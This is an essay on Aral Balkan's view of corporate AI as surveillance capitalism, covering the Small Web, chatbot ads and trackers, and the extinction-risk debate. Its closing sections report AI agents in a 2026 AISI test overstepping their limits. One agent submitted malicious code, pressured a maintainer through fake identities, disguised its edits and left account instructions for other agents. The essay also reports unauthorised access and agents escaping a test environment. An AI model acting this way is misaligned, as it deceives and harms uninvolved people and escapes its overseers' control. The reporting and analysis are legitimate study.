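# Aral Balkan's critique of corporate AI as an extension of surveillance capitalism

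## Balkan's critique of surveillance capitalism before generative AI, 2014–2020

Aral Balkan is a software developer and campaigner in Bray, Ireland. He runs the Small Technology Foundation, a two-person not-for-profit, with Laura Kalbag, who wrote a book on web accessibility. For more than a decade he has argued that companies such as Google and Facebook make money by watching people, and that people should own the technology they depend on. He had worked out most of this position by 2020, two years before ChatGPT popularized generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code after training on large collections of human work). His remarks on AI apply the same argument to a newer technology.

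Balkan objects to surveillance capitalism, a term that the Harvard scholar Shoshana Zuboff made widely known. She means an economy in which companies collect data on people's behaviour to predict and influence it for profit. A search engine needs to know what someone typed to answer a query, but it does not need to keep the query for years, join it to the person's location and reading habits, and sell advertisers a way to reach likely buyers. Zuboff's 2019 book, *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, is about this further use of data.

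### Ind.ie, Ghent and the Small Technology Foundation

Balkan was seven and living in Malaysia when his father brought home a personal computer. He told the podcaster Timothée Bourguignon, in *#280 Aral Balkan tackling the big world with the Small Web*, that the machine was only a tool and did not report on him to anyone. According to his *Biography*, he later worked with Flash, consulted and organised conferences. For some years he assumed that good design would be enough to improve people's lives, but the business model changed his mind. He told Bourguignon that every Google product is really two products, one that people use, such as the mail in Gmail, and another that watches them while they use it. Edward Snowden's disclosures about mass surveillance by intelligence agencies then convinced him that human rights and democracy were at stake.

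He and Kalbag set up Ind.ie, short for "independent", in Brighton in 2014. According to the timeline on the Small Technology Foundation's *About* page, they released an early test version of a program called Heartbeat in 2015, concluded that its technical base could not carry the project further, and put their remaining money into Better Blocker, a tool that blocked web trackers in Apple's Safari browser. The pair left Britain for Sweden in 2016 and moved to Ireland two years later. According to FLOSS Weekly's *FLOSS 753 Transcript* (2023), a machine-generated record of an interview, Balkan feared that a planned British surveillance law would let the government force communications services to build in a back door.

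Their most ambitious attempt was a project with the Belgian city of Ghent to give every citizen a personal place on the web. The foundation dates its start to 2017, and Balkan (2025), in *Web Numbers*, to 2018. They built a working prototype. But a commercial operator managed the city's web suffix, .gent, and Balkan could not persuade it to let people register an address within seconds as part of signing up. After local elections, the city cut the budget. Balkan concluded that private companies should not run public goods and that, because governments change, the project should not depend on public money either.

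Balkan and Kalbag launched the Small Technology Foundation in 2019 as the successor to Ind.ie, and almost immediately found that Apple could decide whether they kept the customers of Better Blocker, an app they had written. The foundation's *News* page records that Apple at first refused to transfer the app to the new Irish organisation. Without the transfer, the app would have lost years of reviews, and existing customers would have had to buy it again to get future updates. Apple later relented.

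### Renting, farming and the Big Web

Balkan gives the fullest statement of his early critique in *What is the Small Web?* (2020), an essay he has since revised. He calls today's centralised web the Big Web, where people rent space on servers owned by large companies, usually without paying money. In exchange, he argues, they give up their privacy, freedom of speech and other human rights, and collectively a democratic future. He calls Google and Facebook "people farmers" because the companies keep people on server farms for what they can get from them, much as a farmer keeps animals. He adds in a footnote that paying money doesn't necessarily protect people from these losses, since the companies can demand both as they grow more powerful.

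This critique rests on an account of how the web became centralised that doesn't depend on anyone at Google having bad intentions. The web has always divided computers into servers, which hold data, and clients, which request it. In the early days many people ran their own servers, so the design looked more equal than it was. One server can serve any number of clients if its owner can afford to expand it. Balkan told Bourguignon that investors saw this, and that venture capital paid for a few servers to grow into today's giants. On this view, surveillance results from the web's architecture and the way these companies raised money, so better behaviour by the same companies would not end it.

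Balkan's claim that advertising-funded platforms profit from detailed records of behaviour is hardly in dispute. His argument is weaker when he links the same system to the elections of Donald Trump and Boris Johnson and to the rise of the far right, because the order of events cannot show how many votes profiling changed. His farming metaphor also leaves out what people get from the services, though he concedes in his remark about two products that they get something.

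Balkan gave a more careful version of the political worry in a January 2020 essay, which he quoted at length five years later. He warned that companies had already built the infrastructure of "techno-fascism", and that an elected authoritarian would only have to take over the controls. This infrastructure consisted of systems for "data capture, classification, and prediction", including machine learning. The argument is that a large store of personal data is dangerous because its next owner may be worse than the present one, and it does not depend on any claim about past elections.

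### How the Small Web works

Balkan's alternative, the Small Web, reverses each feature of the Big Web. Each server runs one application for one person. It holds nobody else's data, so there is no crowd to profile and little advantage in growing large. As more people join, the number of servers grows, but no single organisation grows with it. Balkan wants the server to be a "dumb delivery mechanism" and the owner's device to be the only trusted place, whereas platforms trust their own servers and treat the user's device with suspicion.

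The software he has written since shows what this involves. Kitten is the program that runs on each person's server. A second program, first called Domain and now Catalyst, lets an organisation set up such servers for other people. The process, as Kitten's *Reference* describes it, goes roughly like this:

1. When someone signs up, their own browser generates a secret key of 32 random bytes and shows it as a string of emoji, which they store in a password manager.
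2. The browser computes a matching public key and sends only that to the server. The secret stays on the device.
3. To sign in, the browser signs a message with the secret. The server checks the signature against the public key, so it can recognise its owner without knowing the secret.
4. To write privately to a friend, the browser fetches the public key that the friend's site publishes and combines it with the sender's secret. The friend's browser does the same the other way round, and both arrive at the same encryption key. The servers in between carry only scrambled text.

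None of this is useful to most people if they have to set it up themselves. Balkan told FLOSS Weekly that signing up must be as simple as opening a Facebook account, and he was scathing about free-software developers who think that people unwilling to learn a clumsy tool don't deserve it. His example of a person to design for was a brain surgeon with an operation in the morning.

People own a place created through Catalyst only in a limited sense, because it normally sits on a virtual private server, part of a machine in a hosting company's data centre, for which somebody still pays rent. Reviewers at NLnet, a Dutch foundation that distributes European Union money for internet projects, also objected that a borrowed subdomain gives the borrower little legal standing. Balkan (2022), in *Nlnet Grant Application for Domain*, replied that an address from a commercial registry rests on a contract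 too, and that the difference lies in why the provider offers it. He has since made the server's numerical address the default, which removes the subdomain, but the owner still depends on the hosting company because such addresses ordinarily belong to it. Balkan says that people can, however, move their place to another host, or to a small computer plugged into the router at home. In the 2020 essay he defines ownership in this negative sense, as "not owned by anyone else".

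Kitten's documentation also acknowledges a security gap. The server sends the code that generates the secret key, and the browser cannot yet check whether anyone has tampered with it. Someone who uses another organisation's host must therefore trust that server, at least when the key is generated. Kitten's *Reference* advises activists whom a state might target not to use the system.

### The principles, and the case against venture capital

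The Small Web is one application of a broader set of design rules that Balkan and Kalbag call Small Technology. The Small Technology Foundation lists ten. Five of them bear on AI:

- Private by default: a tool keeps everything to its owner until the owner chooses to share it. A privacy setting that people must find and switch on fails the test.
- Zero knowledge: whoever makes or hosts the tool cannot read the data, even if they want to.
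- Peer to peer: people connect directly, and both their data and the algorithms that analyse it stay in spaces they control.
- Share alike: anyone who improves software taken from the commons, the pool of work that the public shares and no company owns, must give the improvements back on the same terms.
- Non-commercial: the main purpose is human welfare, and a not-for-profit builds the tool. It may still charge for hosting or take donations.

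The last rule excludes venture capital because investors who buy shares in a young company get their money back when it is sold, to a larger firm or on the stock market. A sale therefore counts as success, whatever the founders intended, and the people who rely on the product pass to the new owner along with the company. Balkan and Kalbag want to replace startups with "stayups", organisations that aim to last.

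A service can follow one of Balkan's principles without following another, which weakens his claim that individual ownership of a place on the network is the only way to secure human rights and democracy in a digital age. The non-profit messaging service Signal runs central servers for millions of people but cannot read their messages, so it meets the zero-knowledge rule without giving anyone a server. Signal's users do depend on one organisation to keep the service going, but that is a different problem from surveillance.

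### Who would pay for it

The foundation was short of money because it refused investors. NLnet turned down its applications in 2022 and again in 2024, and Kalbag took contract work to support herself and Balkan. At the end of November 2023, Balkan reported that patrons were giving €457 a month, and compared this with the millions that investors put into trivial social apps.

A reader commented under the same post that hardly anyone pays for Facebook, Gmail or WhatsApp, so hardly anyone would pay for a replacement. The reader suggested an alliance with an established body such as Signal or Mozilla. Balkan answered that five thousand paid domains would be enough and that the foundation did not need millions of customers. He hoped that many other small hosts would appear beside his own. He ruled out Mozilla because most of its money comes from Google.

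At the price he had in mind, about €10 a month, five thousand customers would bring in €50,000 a month before server costs, more than a hundred times what the patrons gave. That target isn't absurd, since Better Blocker, which the foundation sold through Apple's app stores until 2021, had over 40,000 users on iPhones and iPads and 15,000 on Macs by the foundation's own count. But a tracker blocker works even if nobody else has it, whereas a social site is of little use until one's friends are there, and Balkan would be asking for a payment every month. His answer shows how two people could earn a living, but not how the Small Web would displace the Big Web, and five thousand subscribers would make no visible difference to Google. Kitten's *Frequently-Asked Questions (FAQs)* page says the software will scale for its intended purpose, but not for farming people's data.

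### The tools in 2026

Kitten's *Technical Manual* covers a release of 16 November 2026 that includes version 1 of Kitten's programming interface, the first version Balkan considers stable enough for other developers to build on. The common protocol that Small Web sites are meant to use to communicate with one another is still unfinished, and end-to-end encryption does not work in Safari because of a fault in Apple's browser engine.

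Twelve years after Ind.ie began, Balkan has backed his critique with a working toolkit for developers, but the part meant for everyone else is further behind. In 2025 he planned a soft launch for 2026 of the first Catalyst host and of Yarn, the personal social site that people would get by default. Catalyst's *About* page, on what looks like a test server, already promises a place of one's own with "no technical knowledge required". As of early December 2026 there is no sign of a public launch, and no evidence yet on whether ordinary people would move to sites of their own.

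### How a large language model is trained and used

The AI systems that Balkan went on to criticise are mostly large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A developer starts by gathering enormous amounts of text, much of it from the public web, and splitting it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Training usually measures the model's error as −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually follows in the text. The error is about 1.39 if *p* is 0.25, and 0.69 if *p* is 0.5. The training program then adjusts all the parameters slightly to lower the error, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Further training with example answers, human ratings and automatically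 checked tasks turns the text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

Most people then use the model as they use any other service on the Big Web. They type a question into a browser or an app, which sends it to the company's servers. There the model computes probabilities for the next token, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. The servers ordinarily have to process the question in readable form, so the company can keep a copy and, depending on its terms and the customer's settings, may train later models on the conversation. The exception is an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters. Anyone with a powerful enough computer can download it and run it at home without sending their questions anywhere, although the developer may still keep the training data secret.

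## His ownership test for AI, 2018–2021, applied to today's chatbots

Balkan explained how he would judge AI in two short posts on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, before ChatGPT was released. He wrote the first on 19 July 2018, in reply to a user called h. h had argued that software which learns from people's behaviour is not always bad but that for-profit recommendation software always is, and had challenged anyone to name an exception. Balkan responded by paraphrasing the historian of technology Melvin Kranzberg, who said that technology is neither good nor bad, nor neutral, and offered a different criterion: "who owns and controls it?" With any "smart" technology, he wrote, the question is who gets smarter about whom. If the AI and the data collection stay on our own devices, and only we have access, we get smarter about ourselves, which he thought was compatible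 with democracy. Under surveillance capitalism, "corporations get smarter about us", which he called feudal.

The second post, dated 15 January 2021, is stricter. In it, Balkan accepts only free and open AI as ethical, presumably in the free-software sense that anyone may use, study and change it. He says AI that handles personal data must run on devices the person owns and controls, and AI that handles communal data must belong to everyone. He calls anything that corporations own and control unethical "to begin with".

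The name "ownership test" is not Balkan's, but it fits both posts. Under the 2018 wording, a company's software could arguably pass if it ran privately on its user's machine, but the 2021 wording also requires the software to be free and open.

Both posts drew objections. In 2018 a correspondent mostly agreed, but warned that people who control their own data may face hundreds of permissions that few of them understand, so designers would have to add the equivalent of training wheels. In 2021 a user called Mr_Teatime asked Balkan to exempt industrial data. Some turbine manufacturers monitor their turbines while the customer owns the data, and both sides learn something useful. Balkan agreed at once and added that he had no interest in the corporate world. So he objects to corporate power over people, and what companies do with data about their own machines doesn't bother him.

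Another user replied that AI cannot be open source "by design", but gave no reason. The most likely reason is that nobody wrote a language model's parameters or can read them the way people read source code. But a developer can publish the parameters, training data and training code, so that anyone with enough computing power can repeat or change the training, though few people have that much. Balkan did not specify how much of this is required for AI to be "free and open".

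He also did not say how to treat a system that uses both communal and personal data, as every chatbot does. Its developer trains it on the writing of millions of people, and its users tell it about their marriages and their health. On the plainest reading, such a system has to pass both halves of the 2021 test, so everyone must own the model and each person must run it on their own machine. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all fail because of who owns them, but that doesn't settle whether they are surveillance products.

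### Scraped text

Zuboff's definition turns on predicting and influencing behaviour. AI companies get data from people in three ways, and only some of them fit it.

When a developer copies a food blogger's recipes to train a model, it takes her work without asking and may compete with her. But the model learns to predict the next word, not to predict or change what the blogger will do, and OpenAI denies in *Consumer Privacy* that it builds profiles from public data. Scraping instead fits an older complaint of Balkan's, that whoever takes from the commons should give back on the same terms. Scraping does help give models an ability that others can use for surveillance. Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Conversations*, cite earlier research in which language models inferred sensitive facts about people from innocuous text.

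American courts have treated scraping as a copyright question and have not settled it. According to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026), two California judges found in June 2025 that AI companies had made fair use of books, though one added that such copying will often be illegal. Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle separate claims over pirated copies, and the settlement won final approval in July 2026. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a rival legal search tool on summaries from the Westlaw database. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so its ruling doesn't settle the question for chatbots. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

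None of these cases could give Balkan what he asks for. A court can make a company pay the people whose books it copied, but the company would still own the model.

### Conversations kept for training

OpenAI's privacy policy of April 2026 allows the company to train the models behind ChatGPT on what people type unless they opt out (OpenAI, 2026). In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI promises not to train on business customers' data, or on data sent through its programming interface, unless the customer opts in. By the end of 2025, the other large companies had similar defaults for ordinary users. Google could train on Gemini chats while a user's activity setting was on, Anthropic could train on Claude chats unless the user refused, and Meta could train on conversations with its assistant.

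Training on chats is a borderline case. The company records what people do, and it does so for profit. But Zuboff separates data that a company uses to improve its service from the surplus that it uses to predict behaviour for somebody else's benefit, and this looks more like improvement. It would count as surveillance capitalism if a company trained its model to keep people talking. OpenAI says it does not optimise for time spent.

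Balkan's 2018 question gives a clearer answer here than Zuboff's definition does. The company gets smarter from users' conversations, and those users cannot see or control what it learned.

### Conversations used for advertising

OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026 for adults on its Free and low-cost Go plans. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, by 21 October ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns.

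An advertiser describes the kinds of conversation where its product might be relevant. Osmundson (2026) explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* that, as a user chats, a purpose-built OpenAI language model works out what the user wants across several turns of the conversation. OpenAI's system then writes its own queries and matches ads to them. Southern (2026) adds in *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* that advertisers cannot see these queries. The system weighs relevance against each advertiser's bid and places the winning ad under the answer. If the user has left personalisation on, the choice can also draw on past chats, stored memories and ads the user clicked or hid.

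Advertisers can also target ChatGPT users with data from outside the conversation. In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, Cox (2026) describes how the news site 404 Media bought two ads, both warning that ChatGPT isn't private, to see what the system offered. An advertiser can upload a list of email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, and OpenAI checks which of them belong to its users. Someone may therefore see an ad in ChatGPT because they once gave a shop their phone number. The list needs at least 25,000 matches before the advertiser can target the people on it, which prevents anyone from singling out one person. OpenAI told Cox that it usually deletes the files within 24 hours.

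OpenAI promises in its help page *Ads in ChatGPT* that ads never influence answers, advertisers get only totals such as views and clicks, and it never sells user data. People on the Free plan can also refuse ads if they accept fewer messages and features. These are real limits, but they don't take ChatGPT outside Zuboff's definition, because Google and Facebook have also mostly sold access to audiences and kept the records to themselves. Some data does leave OpenAI. The Keyword reported that from 30 April 2026 OpenAI's American privacy policy disclosed that it shares cookie and device identifiers with marketing partners and receives purchase data from advertisers. ConductAtlas, which summarises company policies, describes the September version as allowing "cross-context behavioral advertising", meaning ads targeted by what people do across different sites and services.

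An ad for grocery delivery under a chat about recipes needs no record of the person. OpenAI's European policy explicitly distinguishes generic ads like this from personalised ones. According to *ChatGPT-Werbung* (Cornelißen, 2026), personalised ads draw on account data and past chats and need the user's consent, while generic ads use the current chat, location, time of day and type of device, and OpenAI relies on its own "legitimate interest" to show them. Personalised ads clearly fit Zuboff's definition, but generic ads fit it only weakly. ChatGPT is therefore a surveillance product in her sense for a free user in Chicago who has never opened the settings. The case is much weaker for a subscriber on the ad-free Plus plan.

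The other companies differ more from each other than Balkan's blanket verdict suggests. Proton, which has an interest in the matter because it sells privacy software, notes that Google places ads in its AI Mode search and that Meta uses conversations with its AI to personalise ads on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's practice is the clearest example of surveillance capitalism among them, since it adds the conversation to a profile the company already had. Anthropic promised in *Claude is a space to think*, in February 2026, to keep its chatbot free of ads. It argued that advertising would reward a company for keeping people in the chat and that such incentives tend to grow once in place, but it left itself room to revisit the decision. Claude therefore does well on advertising but still fails Balkan's test, which covers much more than surveillance, because a corporation owns it.

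### Trackers on the page

Chatbot companies also pass data to outsiders through ordinary tracking scripts on their websites. Jazlan and colleagues opened new accounts on 20 chatbots, typed "pregnancy test near me" into each and recorded the traffic. Seventeen shared information with at least one third party. Three sent readable pieces of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets site owners replay a visitor's session. Private chat modes, where available, substantially reduced tracking.

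Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 platforms in May 2026 and found how the leak happens. After the first question, a chatbot typically generates a title for the conversation and puts it in the page. Tracking scripts that read product names on shop pages read this title in the same way and send it to the tracker. Twenty-one platforms leaked titles to trackers, and nine leaked the exact prompt. Of the 13 general-purpose chatbots that leaked titles or prompts, 11 also gave trackers the user's email address, so the trackers could link the question to a named person. People have filed class actions against OpenAI and Perplexity alleging such leaks.

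Bekos and colleagues describe the capture as inadvertent, and an unplanned leak is carelessness rather than a business model. The capture also isn't confined to companies that sell ads. Jazlan and colleagues found that Claude's page title included a word from the prompt, and that another company's customer-support widget collected the title. Gemini contacted no third parties, but it sent the page title to Google Analytics. It does better than its rivals on a count of third parties only because Google owns both the chatbot and the tracker. In a case like this, asking who owns the system reveals more than a privacy audit does.

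### One health question, asked three ways

Suppose someone asks: "Could my anxiety tablets be the reason I can't sleep?"

| Where they ask | What the operator learns | Training and ads | Balkan's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free ChatGPT account in the US, default settings | OpenAI gets the question, the account it came from, a rough location and the time | OpenAI may train on it; no ad appears beside it | Fails |
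| Business account | OpenAI gets the question; the employer may have access too | No training by default, no ads | Fails |
| Open-weight model on a laptop, offline | Nothing | None | Passes the 2018 version; the 2021 version depends on the model |

OpenAI keeps ads away from conversations about personal health, but its help page doesn't address whether such a conversation can affect an ad in a later chat about, for example, mattresses. OpenAI can sort the messages it receives. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Chengpeng Mou, an OpenAI executive, who said that anonymised American data showed about 600,000 healthcare messages a week from people who live at least half an hour's drive from a hospital, and that seven in ten messages were sent outside clinic hours. Those figures would be useful to a health ministry, but they are also a good example of a corporation getting smarter about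 us.

The company can know individuals just as closely. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2025) reproduced a profile ChatGPT had compiled of one user, including the share of conversations that had gone badly, and warned of "intimate surveillance".

The business contract limits what OpenAI may do with the question about the tablets, but the question still reaches OpenAI's servers in readable form, and the company keeps some data. The exception Balkan granted in 2021 would cover an engineer's question about the firm's turbines, but would hardly cover a question about the engineer's own insomnia.

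Nobody else learns anything when the chatbot runs on the laptop, provided the program really works offline. Development Gateway (2026), a non-profit that works on data and technology, notes that many people still don't know they can run a chatbot this way. It also concedes that such a model may be less capable. That matters for a medical question, because bad advice about stopping the tablets could do the person more harm than any advertisement. Balkan's test does not assess whether the answer is right.

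Running a model on a laptop also doesn't make someone its owner in the full sense Balkan used in 2021. If Google published the model, Google chose the training data and will decide whether to release another version. But Google can't take back the copy on the laptop, and that may be enough ownership for someone who mainly wants privacy.

### Public models

Universities have tried to fill the gap. Researchers in Slovenia built GaMS, a language model for Slovene, which the University of Ljubljana (2026) presents as a step away from dependence on foreign corporations. But they built it by further training Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models on Slovene text, so Slovenia controls only the adaptation.

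Switzerland's Apertus comes closer to what Balkan described. Two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained it from scratch with the national supercomputing centre and released it in September 2025. They published the parameters, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data. This is the best available answer to the user who thought AI could not be open source. Running the smaller version of Apertus on one's own laptop meets the personal half of the 2021 test and comes close to meeting the communal half.

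They come near the test but don't pass it, because it requires technology to be "owned and controlled by us all". People all over the world wrote the text Apertus was trained on, and Swiss taxpayers paid for much of the work, but a few institutions make the decisions. The licence also lets a company build a closed product on Apertus without giving anything back, contrary to Balkan and Kalbag's share-alike rule. Anyone who uses Apertus through a hosted website still sends private questions to someone else's server.

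### Whittaker, Varoufakis and the missing post

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, argues that AI came from the surveillance business, a point Balkan's two posts leave out. According to The Star's *AI relies on mass surveillance, warns Signal boss* (2024), she called worries about surveillance and worries about AI "two framings of the same thing", because AI needs huge amounts of data that come from a business model of the 1990s. Axios' *Signal's Meredith Whittaker* (2024) reports that two weeks later she predicted the cost of AI would drive companies to sell personal information.

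Her account of the data is too simple for language models, which learn mostly from web pages, books and code rather than from records of what people click. It better explains the role of money and computing power. The AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, argued in a 2025 report that Google, Meta and Microsoft lead in AI because they had already amassed the data, computers and cash to outspend or buy their rivals. The report also describes AI as something "used on us, not by us", which is close to what Balkan was asking in 2018. OpenAI denies selling anyone's data, but within two years of her forecast it had turned to advertising, citing the cost of running ChatGPT.

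The economist Yanis Varoufakis thinks the term is already out of date, calling AI "light years beyond mere surveillance capitalism" in *Can we escape AI slavery?* (2026). He expects assistants to remember everything a person has said or wanted, and people to depend on them so much that switching to a competitor would feel like a divorce. The assistants' owners could then collect what he calls cloud rents, payments that come from controlling access rather than selling a better product. As a present-day example, he accuses the grocery platform Instacart of setting prices individually for each shopper so that nobody can compare them.

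Varoufakis published this three days after OpenAI, the largest chatbot company, started showing ads, adopting the business model he was declaring obsolete. Anthropic was promising to rely on subscriptions and contracts, which he thinks no AI company can do for long. He may be right about dependence, but he predicts it without offering any measurements. He is close on remedies to Balkan, who had called the arrangement feudal in 2018. Varoufakis wants laws that make rival services work together and, in the longer run, new property rights over data and the machines that process it.

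Balkan himself is not known to have called ChatGPT surveillance capitalism in any post. On 25 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT launched, he described surveillance capitalism as the work of venture-funded startups whose tools do one thing for users and another for the customers who profit from them. He did not mention AI. ChatGPT did not fit that description then because it had no advertisers, but with advertisers it fits fairly well. His December 2023 attack on what he called "Fake Intelligence" was about corporations' profit motive and did not mention surveillance.

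## Why he named corporations as the main danger of AI in 2023

ChatGPT had been public for about four months when Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many others signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in work on the next generation of AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Daniela Amodei of Anthropic signed it. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, suspected that its brevity appealed to them, since it made the technology sound powerful without limiting what they did next. The linguist Emily Bender objected that people should worry about the harm corporations were doing in the name of AI, "not abt Skynet", the murderous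 computer in the *Terminator* films.

Balkan made a similar argument on 26 August 2023, when an account called opengeohub asked what people found scariest about AI, whether it could help against the climate crisis, and how to make it ethical. He answered that the scariest thing was "the corporations that own it and the data that makes it work". He may have meant that the data is frightening too, or only that the corporations also own it, but both readings fit his ownership test. On the climate question, he compared AI to a phone's autocorrect. To make AI ethical, he proposed taxing "trillion-dollar corporations and billionaires to extinction" and building technology "for the commons, funded by the commons". He may have chosen the word "extinction" to mock the May statement, though he doesn't mention it.

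A tax that abolishes billionaires would raise a great deal of money, but only once, so the commons would soon need an ordinary public budget. Balkan had learned in Ghent how unreliable such budgets are. But he asked only for "technology", and may have meant something much cheaper than a public rival to ChatGPT.

People who answer as Balkan did may mean any of three things:

- Corporate power is a greater danger than AI that escapes human control.
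- Talk of extinction serves the AI companies.
- AI systems are too weak to be dangerous in themselves.

Balkan's post states only the claim about corporate power. Another user hinted at the companies' motives, replying that billion-dollar corporations wanted to restrict AI to holders of a government licence and pretending not to know why. The comparison with autocorrect is about whether AI can help the climate, not whether it could do harm. Balkan is not known to have written later about extinction, hype or the companies' lobbying. The closest example is a December 2023 thread on "Fake Intelligence", in which Balkan complains of algorithms "we don't fully understand", a concern many safety researchers also start from, but goes on to blame the profit motive. The arguments about hype and weak systems below therefore come from other people.

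### Corporate power or extinction?

Balkan calls corporations the scariest thing about AI, ranking a danger that already exists above one that depends on forecasts. Some people who had signed the May statement came close to agreeing. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, Schneier admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" before signing. He endorsed a response by Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan, who suspected that most signatories themselves believed runaway AI was some way off and would require a scientific advance nobody could yet foresee. If so, they argued, more urgent risks deserved more weight, including what "power-hungry governments and unscrupulous corporations" would do with existing systems.

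If the most urgent danger is the main one, Balkan's answer was reasonable in 2023. But a remote danger can still deserve attention if it would kill everyone, and attending to one danger doesn't have to mean neglecting another. The environmentalist Bill McKibben, who signed the May statement, told Meyer that he had watched the world ignore climate warnings 35 years earlier and hoped it might deal with one such problem in time.

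Balkan didn't mention governments in his answer, although in 2020 he had warned that an elected authoritarian could take over the infrastructure that companies had built.

### Who gains from talk of extinction

In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with the cigarette makers whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in 1953. The cigarette makers responded to the evidence against smoking by asking for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that the AI industry instead floods the debate with risks that might arise in future. This strategy has an obvious drawback, since anyone who wants to restrain the companies can quote their warnings.

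Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, made a broader case in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, published in his newsletter, Pluralistic, in April 2026. The article grew out of a debate in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's AI. Because Doctorow doesn't think AI is intelligent or that current methods will make it so, he considers worrying about intelligent AI a distraction at best and "at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He worries that bosses will replace workers with software that can't do their jobs, and that an investment bubble will burst and bring down much of the economy.

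Doctorow compares Bengio's position to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite. He asks how anyone would know they had lost the bet. By his figure, the world has already spent more than $1.4 trillion on AI, and no amount of failure would prove that one more investment wouldn't produce superhuman AI.

That objection works better against investors than against Bengio. The money went into building AI, and someone who fears superhuman AI can agree that the spending should stop. Pascal's wager also relies on the stakes being enormous even if the odds are tiny, whereas Doctorow admits that Bengio is very certain superhuman AI is coming. The two men disagree about what AI will be able to do, and the charge of distraction holds only if Doctorow is right.

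Executives' statements also fit badly with the idea that Big Tech invented the doomsday story. If fear of extinction were good for business, the heads of the largest technology companies should have spread it, but most did the opposite. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of AI with general human abilities. Mark Zuckerberg, asked in 2016 whether fears of an AI takeover were valid or hysterical, chose "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos called them overhyped in 2018. The warnings came mainly from smaller, specialised AI companies. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

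Altman played down the danger as OpenAI grew. He may have been sincere and later given way to investors and lawyers, or he may have used the fear while it attracted money and staff and dropped it when it no longer did. Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have set binding safety rules. Companies that wanted regulation to protect them from smaller rivals would be unlikely to have fought it so hard, though they may have wanted different rules.

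Some people who warn about AI have given up their stake in the companies that build it. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google before speaking publicly about the danger. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned that AI could end humanity, and his post spread further than most such warnings. Fortune (2026) attributed this partly to the news that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Companies can profit from fears of extinction, but they aren't the only source of those fears, and a warning can be true even when it serves a company's interests.

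### The British test of July 2026

A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of a British government department, is evidence against the view that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous. AISI was measuring how well AI agents, meaning models that carry out long tasks by themselves, could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of those runs used the live internet to target real people and organisations. Nine of the ten runs involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

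In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and created several fake identities to pressure a real maintainer into approving the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. One agent left instructions for other agents on the code-sharing site GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them.

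A human maintainer rejected the malicious code. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had kept the attempt from succeeding.

The people who set up the test had made this possible. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. It had not told the agents to keep away from real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible to solve within its scope. A defender of Balkan's view could fairly say that the blame lies with the people and institutions in charge.

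These choices explain how Mythos 5 could reach GitHub, but not why it deceived people once it got there. In some runs it went out of bounds even though it had the information it needed to solve the task as intended. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It also frequently concluded that its targets were part of the test, and gave invalid reasons for this. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models.

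People also do not always choose such conditions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad.

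Mythos 5 tried to pressure one software maintainer and failed, and even success would have been far less serious than wiping out humanity. But it pursued its task by means that neither its maker nor its operator wanted, against people who had nothing to do with the test, so we can no longer claim that AI systems are too weak to be dangerous in themselves.

### Would public ownership help?

When Balkan asked in 2018 who "owns and controls" a technology, he assumed that whoever owns it also controls it. In the British test, Anthropic owned the model and a public body operated it. For about three days, from 25 to 28 July, neither controlled what it was doing on GitHub.

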